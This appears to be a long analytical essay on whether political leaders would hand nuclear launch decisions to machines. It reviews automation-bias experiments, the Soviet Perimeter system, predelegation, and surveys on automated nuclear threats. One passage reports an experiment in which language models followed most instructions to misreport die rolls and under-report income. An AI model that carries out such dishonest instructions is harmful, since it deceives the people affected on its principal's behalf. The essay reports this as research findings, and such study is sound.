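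Experts seem harder to move. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers scored reliance on the AI as

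|*final* − *first*| / (|*final* − *AI*| + |*final* − *first*|)

where *first* is the expert's unaided estimate, *final* the estimate made with the AI, and *AI* the machine's own. A score of 0 means that the expert didn't budge and 1 means that the expert adopted the machine's number. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, about half a standard deviation. Some of that may be noise. Hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, and this raises the score even for an expert who ignores the machine.

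The countdown did not make the experts accept bad advice more often. They abandoned a correct judgment after the AI's advice in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7 percent in each case). The average error in those estimates was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were so few cases, and the errors varied so widely, that the difference may be due to chance.

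Two further papers cover the same 28 people. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report that the time limit was the average pace of the fastest person in a trial run, so the pressure was considerable. They also found that this pressure weakened the experts' habit of favouring AI estimates that agreed with their own mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) calculated that the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, but still gave slightly more to their own first estimate. The more experienced experts depended on the AI less.

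People can rely more on a machine without trusting it more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both faces belonged to the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their own. They did so in 17.7 percent of cases after two seconds and 14.8 percent after ten, a small effect (*d* = 0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation). An earlier attempt with an easier set of faces found no significant effect.

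Hua and colleagues point out that people who have had only a glimpse make more mistakes, so they disagree with an accurate machine more often and have more chances to switch. Their published averages imply that unaided accuracy was about 63 percent after two seconds and 68 percent after ten. By a rough calculation, the extra disagreements alone would produce about half of the extra switching, even if people were no more likely to give way in each disagreement. Shorter viewing did not significantly increase acceptance of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to settle the question.

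Other experiments found no increase in reliance, or a decrease. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure did not make people depend more on an aid that was right 85 percent of the time. The task was fairly easy and people were more accurate without the aid, so they had little reason to rely on it. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then had limited time to revise. Shortening that time usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

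Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews chosen for the study. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. When the AI's advice came with a written explanation, the time limit made people worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They rushed, taking about 20 seconds per review when they had 30.

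These results suggest that time pressure makes people rely more on a machine mainly when the task is hard and the machine seems better at it than a rushed human. A leader with six minutes to decide might well believe that an AI system is better. But nobody can tell that leader how often the system is right about nuclear attacks, whereas Hua and colleagues could say how often a system was right about faces.

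### Taking advice and giving up authority

People made the final decision themselves in all of these experiments. They also seem to have done so in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), where participants worked through scenarios, some of them morally difficult, under limits of four or fifteen seconds, with and without AI assistance. Such studies can show whether time pressure makes people follow a machine's advice, but not whether it makes them let the machine decide without them.

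People seem to treat taking an algorithm's advice and handing it the decision as different choices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants set prices and could adopt an algorithm. Some could use it for recommendations, while others could only outsource the decision to it. Adoption ranged from 45 to 86 percent and was consistently higher for recommendations. It also declined as the experiment went on, especially among those who could only outsource. The experiment didn't involve life-or-death decisions or vary time pressure, but it gives good reason not to read a rise in reliance as a rise in willingness to delegate.

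Speed can also remove people's authority without their choosing to give it up. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute considers a weapon that acts by default under human supervision. If the weapon finishes an action before the human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, although the commander still answers for the result. A cabinet that insisted on a veto in peacetime could lose it this way in a fast crisis, even with every communication link working.

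### What "time pressure" can mean

Writers use "shortage of time" for at least three situations: having little time for one decision, having too many decisions to make at once, and fearing that the other side will act first. The three situations call for different remedies, and the evidence on them is very uneven.

Most laboratory studies test what people do when they have little time for a single decision. Researchers set exact time limits, and either assign people to one at random or have everyone work under each of them in a varied order. But the limits run from two seconds to a minute, and the decisions are about faces, tissue samples and hotel reviews. A cabinet with ten minutes has time to argue, which might expose a machine's mistake or produce a quick consensus around its advice. No crisis game appears to have tested this by assigning decision time at random.

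Military staffs probably struggle more often with too many decisions at once than with a short deadline on one. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that commanders under operational pressure increasingly treat human judgment as a bottleneck to remove, and gives the Israeli system Lavender as an example. If officers really spent 20 seconds on each target it proposed, the length of the list is a likelier reason than a deadline on any one strike. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about their own field, where pressure comes from the backlog of specimens rather than a countdown. The alien puzzle experiment comes closest to testing this, since participants had to get through as many patients as they could in 20 minutes. But the timed group also had a clock on each puzzle, so the effects of the two pressures can't be separated. Pressure from a backlog doesn't apply to a president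 deciding whether to launch, who has only one decision to make.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument relies on the fear of acting second. Six minutes would matter much less to a president who was sure of being able to retaliate the next day. None of the laboratory tasks includes an opponent who gains by moving first. In the International Crisis Wargame, every team in the second scenario read that the enemy was considering a nuclear strike, so there was no group without that threat for comparison. The claim that this fear leads people to automate is therefore still only an assertion.

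A crisis game could separate the fear of acting second from haste. Organisers could give half the teams ten minutes and the other half fifty. Within each half, they could tell some teams that their missiles would survive a first strike and others that most would not. If haste matters, the ten-minute teams should automate more even when their missiles are safe. If the fear of acting second matters, teams with exposed missiles should automate more even with fifty minutes to think. With 115 teams, as in the International Crisis Wargame, the organisers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in automation from 10 percent of teams to 31 percent. They would probably miss a much smaller rise.

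## Do leaders turn to machines because they distrust their subordinates?

Leaders often have reason to distrust the people who carry out their orders, but there is no well-documented case of a leader automating a nuclear launch for that reason. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, though in the most detailed accounts a duty officer takes the last step. In experiments, people refuse some instructions that machines carry out, but researchers have seldom let participants choose whether a human or a machine carries out their instructions.

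### The leader's problem

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. The leader is the principal, and the officers are agents who may have different goals and know things the leader doesn't. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to people who delegate to AI. A president needs officers to pass on and carry out an order to fire a missile, and they might refuse, fire before the order comes, or turn the weapons on the president in a coup. A machine has no conscience or ambitions, so in theory it launches when, and only when, its instructions call for it.

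The strength of this argument depends on what the leader fears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 crews control one missile each, and that each crew has a 10 percent chance of refusing to launch. If the crews decide independently, they will launch about 90 missiles. Now suppose that one machine replaces all the crews, and that there is a 10 percent chance that a disloyal technician has disabled it. The average number of missiles launched is the same, but there is a 10 percent chance that none is launched. A leader who fears refusal is therefore safer with many separate crews than with one machine that is as reliable as each crew. The crews lose this advantage if they all refuse together, as they might in a mutiny.

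The machine looks better if the leader fears a launch without orders, because one crew is enough to start a war. If each of the 100 crews has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing without orders, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent. If five equally trustworthy technicians control a machine instead, the chance is 0.05 percent. But a rogue technician might be able to fire all the missiles, not just the one that a rogue crew would fire.

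### Autocrats who fear a coup

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that automation might especially attract a regime that fears a coup by its military elite, because it could let a few trusted people control the nuclear forces. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, builds on this idea and expects authoritarian nuclear states such as China, North Korea and Pakistan to be more willing to automate than democracies, where officials answer for their decisions and soldiers are used to civilian control.

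A leader who hands decisions to machines still has to trust people. Someone has to write the software, maintain it and supply its data, and any of them could sabotage it or build in a way to take control. Johnson more or less concedes this when he writes of "a small circle of trusted officials". A ruler may reasonably prefer a small circle, since fifty people are easier to watch or reward than several thousand. But each of the fifty has more power than a missile officer had, and most rulers can't check the software themselves.

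The United States had this trouble with a much simpler device. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered numerical locks on every nuclear weapon so that a rogue officer couldn't fire one. But the officers whom the locks were meant to control also had to operate them. According to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson 2009, Wired), Strategic Air Command resented the locks and set all the codes to zeros. The Defense Department didn't find out until 1977.

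Subordinates can also distort the information that goes into a machine. The KGB built a computer program called VRYAN to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to send in information that matched what the leaders already believed, and the program's assessments then reinforced the leaders' fears. An autocrat whose subordinates are afraid to bring bad news would have the same problem with a newer system.

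Johnson gives no example of a regime that automated its nuclear forces because it feared a coup. China, the country he discusses most, keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, which already makes it hard for officers to fire without permission and requires no AI. If an autocracy did automate, its motive would also be hard to identify. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation mainly from states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike, and a government like North Korea's could easily have that doubt and also fear a coup.

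### What Perimeter was for

The Soviet Union was an autocracy that built at least part of such a machine, called Perimeter. Thompson's description of it relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether any links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down. If no links worked, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person could fire "command missiles", which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving weapons.

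Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a version without the duty officer ever existed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger for the command missiles, judged it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work on it. Several others said the automatic trigger did enter service, to be activated only in a crisis. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. Some specialists think even the semi-automatic account is exaggerated and that Perimeter is just a way to send orders by rocket when other links are down.

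An internal complaint from 1985 supports the view that the fully automatic machine never entered service. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry, wrote that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. He would hardly have complained if the country already had one, although Soviet secrecy was so tight that even the chief arms negotiator had never heard of Perimeter. The interviews may also conflict less than they seem to. Horowitz and colleagues note that the officials who said the system was active were vague about how automatic it was. They may have meant that the sensors and the transfer of authority were automatic, while Danilevich was talking about a launch with no human involved. Most likely, Perimeter automated everything up to the decision to fire and left that decision to a person. But this reading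 depends on old men's memories of a secret programme, and Yarynich was proud of his part in it.

Yarynich and a former space official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter's purpose was to restrain the Soviet side. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who might otherwise want to launch on an uncertain warning. After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar alert and impact. A leader who was unsure about an alert could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation was still possible.

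The interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published give this account some support. In the 1960s Defense Minister Grechko and other military leaders wanted the ability to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, but Prime Minister Kosygin forbade them even to discuss it. Political leaders later insisted on making retaliation a workable alternative, partly through command missiles, because they wanted to remove the reason for striking first.

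Perimeter may therefore have been a response to distrust, mainly of ministers and generals who might panic. It did very little to guard against subordinates who might refuse an order. Thompson writes that the person in the bunker could be a 25-year-old junior officer, and Yarynich stressed that this officer "can" launch, not that he must. When asked, Yarynich said he didn't know what he would do in the bunker himself. A government worried mostly about disobedience would not have given the final decision to a lone officer who had just lost contact with all his superiors.

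Perimeter did guard against an officer who wanted to fire too soon. He received the authority to launch only after a leader had switched the system on, the sensors had detected explosions and the communication links had failed. American commanders with predelegated authority had to judge for themselves whether the conditions for using it had been met. Perimeter could be seen as a form of predelegation for a government that trusted its officers less. This is a more modest version of the autocracy hypothesis, and it fits the facts better.

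### American commanders and a Soviet watch officer

American presidents had at least as much reason to worry about officers acting too soon. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them" before they took off. He was describing a first strike that he would order himself. Feaver and Geers add that LeMay believed he had gained launch authority in practice.

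Eisenhower went ahead with predelegation anyway. According to the National Security Archive, he began in the mid-1950s with nuclear weapons for air defence and came to support broader instructions that let certain commanders respond to other kinds of attack. The Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of instructions for top commanders to late 1959. The declassified part of the instructions to Strategic Air Command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, covers an authenticated nuclear attack on the United States when the Joint Chiefs of Staff cannot be reached. Those terms, as written, would have ruled out the strike LeMay had in mind.

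Eisenhower did not take the commanders' obedience for granted. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and told his defence secretary to brief the commanders so that they all understood "the letter and the spirit" of the document. In a 1958 meeting about nuclear air defence, he cited the military theorist Clausewitz on war as a political act and said that civil authorities would naturally seek control. Later governments narrowed or withdrew the authority. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended that a conventional attack should no longer trigger a nuclear response under the plan, and in 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the arrangements.

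The United States could also have automated retaliation. Thompson points out that it had command missiles and sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, but never combined them into an automatic system because it feared accidents. Instead, it kept crews in the air who could order retaliation if the command centres on the ground were gone. Johnson could reply that his theory predicts this behaviour from a democracy. The comparison with the Soviet Union somewhat supports him, but two countries are too few to establish a rule about regimes, especially when both kept a human in the last step.

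The best-known example of why a leader might want that human also comes from the Soviet Union. In 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles with its "highest" level of confidence. Petrov had a "funny feeling" in his gut and thought the chance of a real attack was about 50 percent. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right.

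Petrov's decision could trouble a leader. He withheld a warning he thought was as likely to be real as false, and if the attack had been real, the leadership would have lost some of the few minutes it had to respond. A leader who wanted strict obedience would have preferred a machine that passed on every high-confidence alert, but that machine would have reported an American attack that wasn't happening. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, however, and his superiors might also have doubted the alert. His case is good evidence for keeping people in early warning, but weaker evidence about whether an officer with a launch key would show the same restraint.

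### Do machines obey when people won't?

Laboratory evidence supports this part of the argument fairly well. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf. Higher reports earned more money, so the writers had a reason to ask for lies. The agents were 975 other people and four language models. A second experiment used the same method to study under-reporting of income, with the tax going to the Red Cross.

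Human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models followed about 95 percent of these instructions in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in the tax task. But adding one sentence that forbade any misreporting of the rolls ended the models' usual compliance. This is a problem for a distrustful leader, because anyone who can edit the machine's instructions can make it refuse. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The human agents were strangers recruited online, so they may be a poor guide to missile officers, who have trained for years to follow one particular order.

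The people giving instructions took little advantage of the machines' obedience. In the die-roll task, they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 83 percent of income and humans 85 percent. In a supplementary study, people picked their agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. That choice resembles a leader's choice of a reliable tool, though only a few cents were at stake.

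### Handing over the choice, and the blame

A leader may also want distance from the decision to launch. A Soviet general who attended a 1972 exercise said that Brezhnev "trembled" when he had to push a launch button, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Yarynich praised Perimeter because it would "remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". If giving the order is that hard, a machine might appeal even to a leader whose officers are completely loyal.

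*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people prefer a machine for this reason. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's pay. The agent was another human for a randomly chosen half, and an algorithm that performed exactly as well as the humans in the room for the rest. Forty-six percent of those offered a human delegated, compared with 56 percent of those offered the algorithm. That difference could easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

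The participants whose pay was at stake could reward or punish the person who had made the choice. When things went wrong, people who had delegated to a machine received 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference. People who had delegated to a human received 10 cents more, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that it is easier to shift blame onto machines. But that conclusion depends on the difference between the 44 cents and the 10 cents, and a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if people treated delegation to machines and to humans alike. The evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to a human is therefore weak, and the participants didn't seem to expect it to.

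Vague instructions seem to encourage dishonesty more than delegating to a machine does by itself. In another of the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. About 75 percent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll, and only about 15 percent when they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" toward "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues think that the dial let people get the lie without spelling it out. Yet when delegation was optional, about half of the participants chose it whichever method they had, so the dial didn't make people more likely to delegate. A launch system like Perimeter would give a leader less moral cover than the dial did, because whoever approves its launch conditions has to state explicitly when to start killing people.

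People can also get this distance by delegating to another human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and others in which people tended to hire the human agents who would give the least money away.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 40 people, in pairs, took turns as commander and victim. The commander lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly decided whether to order a real, mildly painful electric shock to the victim in return for a little money. Either a person or a simple robot then pressed the button. Commanders did not order significantly more shocks through the robot than through the person. They rated their own responsibility at 82 percent with the robot and 81 percent with the person, but at only 56 percent when they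 were passing on the experimenter's orders. The scans also showed no difference between robot and person, though with 23 usable scans the study could have detected only a large one.

These commanders didn't feel less responsible when a machine did the work. The experiment can't show whether they would have chosen the robot, because the researchers assigned it. The human agent also never disobeyed, so the experiment didn't test the disobedience a distrustful leader worries about.

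People who have tried delegating often don't want to continue. Köbis and colleagues found that 74 percent of participants preferred to do the task themselves in future, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports a similar preference after a group game in which programmed agents played for people. Soldiers may prefer human agents because they have something to lose. Horowitz and colleagues cite a survey by Schneider and MacDonald of the controllers who call in air strikes near ground troops. The controllers tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, and Schneider and MacDonald explain that they thought such pilots had "skin in the game". Others in the military dispute the finding, and drones also have human pilots, who fly them remotely.

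*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely asked people how far they would trust an AI agent and a human worker with the same activity. Schneider's two crisis games can't show whether distrust of subordinates leads leaders to use machines, because neither game varied the officers' loyalty. The team in the International Crisis Wargame that let lower-level commanders launch after a cyberattack evidently trusted them more than it trusted the network. We don't know whether it would have turned to a machine if its briefing had mentioned a mutiny.

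The hypothesis rests on history and reasoning, and hardly at all on simulation. Experiments support its premise that machines refuse less often than people, but they don't show that leaders choose machines for that reason. The historical evidence is, if anything, slightly against it. American leaders knew what LeMay was like and still gave launch authority to commanders. Soviet leaders apparently considered doing without the officer in the bunker, but kept him.

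## Do leaders automate to make their threats believable?

There is a good argument that leaders should be tempted to automate their threats to make them believable, but no leader is known to have done so for that reason. In experiments, people in a threatened country were somewhat more willing to back down when a machine, rather than a leader, would carry out the threat. But the participants were all on the threatened side, so the results can't show whether a leader making the threat would choose to automate it.

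### Why giving up control can help

A nuclear power has trouble making another nuclear power believe its threats, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. The RAND strategist Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, called this a "built-in implausibility". The first remedy he lists is for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this with an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy may have been advancing in the hope that the army would run, but now the army can only fight, so the enemy has to decide whether a fight is worth it. Political scientists call this "tying hands". Predelegation can serve the same purpose. Schelling thought that proposals to give field commanders authority over nuclear weapons were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military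 boldness, or at least to make the enemy think so.

Leaders have sometimes talked as if retaliation would be automatic. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically". Schelling granted that this might have intimidated somebody, but he didn't want the American government to depend on a similar ritual. He also thought such threats were hard to make convincing, because the enemy would expect the government to reconsider at the last moment and offer what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

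In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation commits a leader more completely than predelegation or a high state of alert, because with those a person still has a last chance not to fire. A computer won't hold back because a launch is suicidal, unless someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that automation leaves some human choice, since someone has to build the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

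### How likely the strike has to seem

A threat can work even if the target thinks the threatener probably won't carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that yielding costs the target 10, a nuclear strike costs it 100, and defiance costs nothing if no strike follows. If the target puts the chance of a strike at *p*, defiance has an expected cost of 100*p*. Yielding is the better choice once

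100*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.10

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) writes this threshold as 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is how much worse a strike is than yielding, divided by how much better successful defiance is than yielding. Here *X* is 90 divided by 10, or 9, so the threshold is again 10 percent.

Now suppose the target thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the leader would really order a strike. It defies the threat. Then the leader announces that a machine will decide. The target thinks that the machine, if it is on, would fire with a chance of 80 percent, which allows for faults and overrides. If *m* is the chance that the machine really is on, the target's estimate becomes

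*p* = 0.80*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*)

This passes 10 percent once *m* is above about 7 percent, so even a target that strongly suspects a bluff should yield. But if yielding means losing 40 instead of 10, *m* has to reach about 47 percent. An announcement that the target doubts might therefore be enough to win a minor concession, but probably not to make a country abandon an ally.

Accidents weaken the threat. Schelling compares the problem to a watchdog that bites passers-by as well as trespassers. If the machine might fire by mistake even after the target has yielded, with a chance of *e*, then yielding costs 10 + 100*e*, and the target should yield only if

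*p* − *e* > 0.10

A risk of accident that is the same whether or not the target gives in is no reason to give in. Automation makes the threat more effective only if it adds more danger to defying the threat than to complying with it.

### Three experiments on an invasion of Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs), after publicly registering their predictions. Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia because it has made no public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, China, Britain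 and France have all made some.

One version of the text added that "Putin would make the final decision" and that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military. The automated version described the response as "completely automated" and said that Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. It added that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision and that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

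In September 2023, 800 UK citizens each read one of these two explicit threats. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said how far they would support Britain in crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO respected the line. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed about 1,060 more citizens in February 2024, this time removing the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might allow an override. They used this softer wording again with 117 MPs in October 2024. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

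This is how the automated threat compared with the threat under Putin's control:

| | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Higher: support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
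| Expected chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The public consistently found the automated threat more believable, but the MPs did not. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a wider audience, puts the public's increase at over 13 points. This figure may come from the 2024 survey, because the article mentions a sample of over 1,000 citizens.

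Even the 12.3-point increase is small, given that respondents had read that the system was on and would fire automatically. Someone who took that literally should have put the chance of a strike close to 100 percent, so many respondents evidently expected the machine to fail or Putin to stop it. Some of the increase may also come from the broader trigger described in the automated version. Any NATO missile launch, or the mere deployment of strike aircraft, could set off the system, whereas the basic threat concerned attacks on Russian forces in Estonia.

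The result for MPs is the most interesting because they are closest to real decision-makers, but it is fragile. Nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten MPs, and the probability of getting such a difference by chance was about 0.02. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports the difference on the full seven-point scale of support, where it was only 0.18 points, with a probability of about 0.04. That test seems to have looked for a change in only one direction. Allowing for either direction would roughly double the probability to 0.08, which researchers wouldn't normally count as statistically significant.

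### Why would MPs back down from a threat they find no more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. Backing down would then let them avoid the worst outcome. But uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself increase the expected loss. An MP who thinks the chance is between 20 and 58 percent, and most likely 39, expects about the same loss as one who is certain it is 39. The explanation works only if MPs dislike the uncertainty itself, which is plausible, since many people do.

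They also suggest that MPs thought they could more easily justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. This explanation seems at least as likely for politicians, and it could be true even if the machine changed no one's estimate of the danger. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

In the 2023 survey, according to *Out of the Loop*, the perceived chance of a strike accounted for a little over a quarter of the automated threat's effect on willingness to back down, so something else was probably affecting the public as well. People may have been more frightened by the idea of a computer starting a nuclear war than by an equal risk of a human starting one.

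Fear of accidents could be part of this. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this fear might help the threatener, because a target that fears an accident may want to end the crisis. But they asked about accidents after NATO had respected the red line. In the 2023 survey, automation raised people's estimates of the chance of a strike after defiance by 12.3 points and of an accident after compliance by more than 13, so the gap between the two, which is what should matter to the target, did not grow. On average, the MPs put the chance of an accident at 28 percent with automation and 26 percent without it, so they thought respecting the line would remove less than a third of the danger in either case.

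People could still reasonably back down if they expected Putin to switch the machine off once NATO had conceded, but respondents weren't told whether he would. Their percentages are also rough, and few of them probably subtracted one from another.

### Objections to the threat itself

A real adversary may not believe that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this doubt from their experiments by having intelligence agencies in the scenario confirm that it was, and they accept that such confirmation would be very hard to get. No government would show a rival the software, since the rival might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to bluff about having them.

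*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* replies that recent progress in AI makes the technical claim easy to believe, and that a rival may also believe it of a leader who is losing a war or is known to distrust the army. A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages may provide some confirmation. The paper adds that the target need not be certain. The earlier calculation supports this when the target would lose little by yielding. In the paper's scenario, though, yielding means abandoning an ally that Britain has promised to defend, and doubt would matter much more. The experiments can't show how much more, because they didn't vary how sure respondents could be.

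Another objection is that threatened countries will respond by arming themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted this, but in the 2023 survey the automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending, opposition to nuclear disarmament or the sense that Russia was dangerous, compared with the non-automated threat. They think that either explicit threat alarmed people so much that automation could add little. Both explicit threats did increase all three compared with a vaguer warning that didn't mention using nuclear weapons. The objection therefore applies to explicit nuclear threats in general, but it still matters to a leader whose realistic alternative is a vague warning, as it often is. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that rearmament takes years, while the threatener needs the concession during the crisis.

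Secrecy is a more basic problem, because a machine that the enemy doesn't know about can't deter or coerce anyone. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system is a poor example of automating to make a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a leader doesn't have to announce the system publicly. A private message to the rival government can also be credible, and deliberate ambiguity could worry the rival with less risk to the leader's reputation. But ambiguity also makes it easier to back out, which tying the leader's hands is supposed to prevent.

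A commentary in War on the Rocks makes the broader objection that once AI is involved in the fighting, leaving nuclear war to chance is too dangerous for any likely bargaining advantage to justify. Schwartz and Horowitz largely agree that states shouldn't do this, but they worry that one might do it anyway.

### An incentive to automate and a choice to automate

The experiments show at most that leaders have an incentive to automate. They measured how people react when a foreign leader automates a threat, and no participant had to decide whether to give up control of their own country's weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects as "modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate. They also write that the MPs' results suggest the incentive is "somewhat limited".

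It looks even weaker when weighed against the danger to the leader who makes the threat. Suppose the leader would gain 10 if the target yielded and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If automation made the target nine percentage points more likely to yield, the leader would gain 0.9 on average, but would lose 1 on average from an extra one-point chance of accidental war. This ignores what happens if the target refuses and the machine fires as threatened. The comparison is rough, because a nine-point fall in MPs' support isn't the same as a nine-point rise in the chance that a government gives way. If Parliament was closely divided, a swing of that size could decide whether the government gives way.

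A leader who is about to lose a war, and perhaps power, might accept much worse odds, but may not need a machine to make a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz cite reporting that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, even though Putin had not announced any automatic launch system.

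In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues that states are deeply averse to letting a computer carry out a commitment to go to war. He finds that no state has done so, not even the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system. The argument is part of his wider case against Schelling. In a summary of his book, *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) writes that states usually want to keep their freedom to avoid a war, even when giving it up would make their threats stronger. The alliance treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed all let members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Reiter also denies that the small American forces in Europe were meant as a "trip wire", a force whose destruction would draw the United States into war. Schelling had called that their acknowledged purpose.

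If Reiter is right about the history, leaders have had little reason to think that tying their own hands would work. PRIO, a research institute in Oslo, summarises his findings as showing essentially no cases in which deliberately raising the risk of war won concessions. His evidence is a better guide to what leaders choose than a survey of the people they threaten. But most of it comes from a period when reliable automatic systems were much harder to build, so leaders may have refused them partly because they doubted the technology, and those doubts should fade sooner than leaders' reluctance to lose control.

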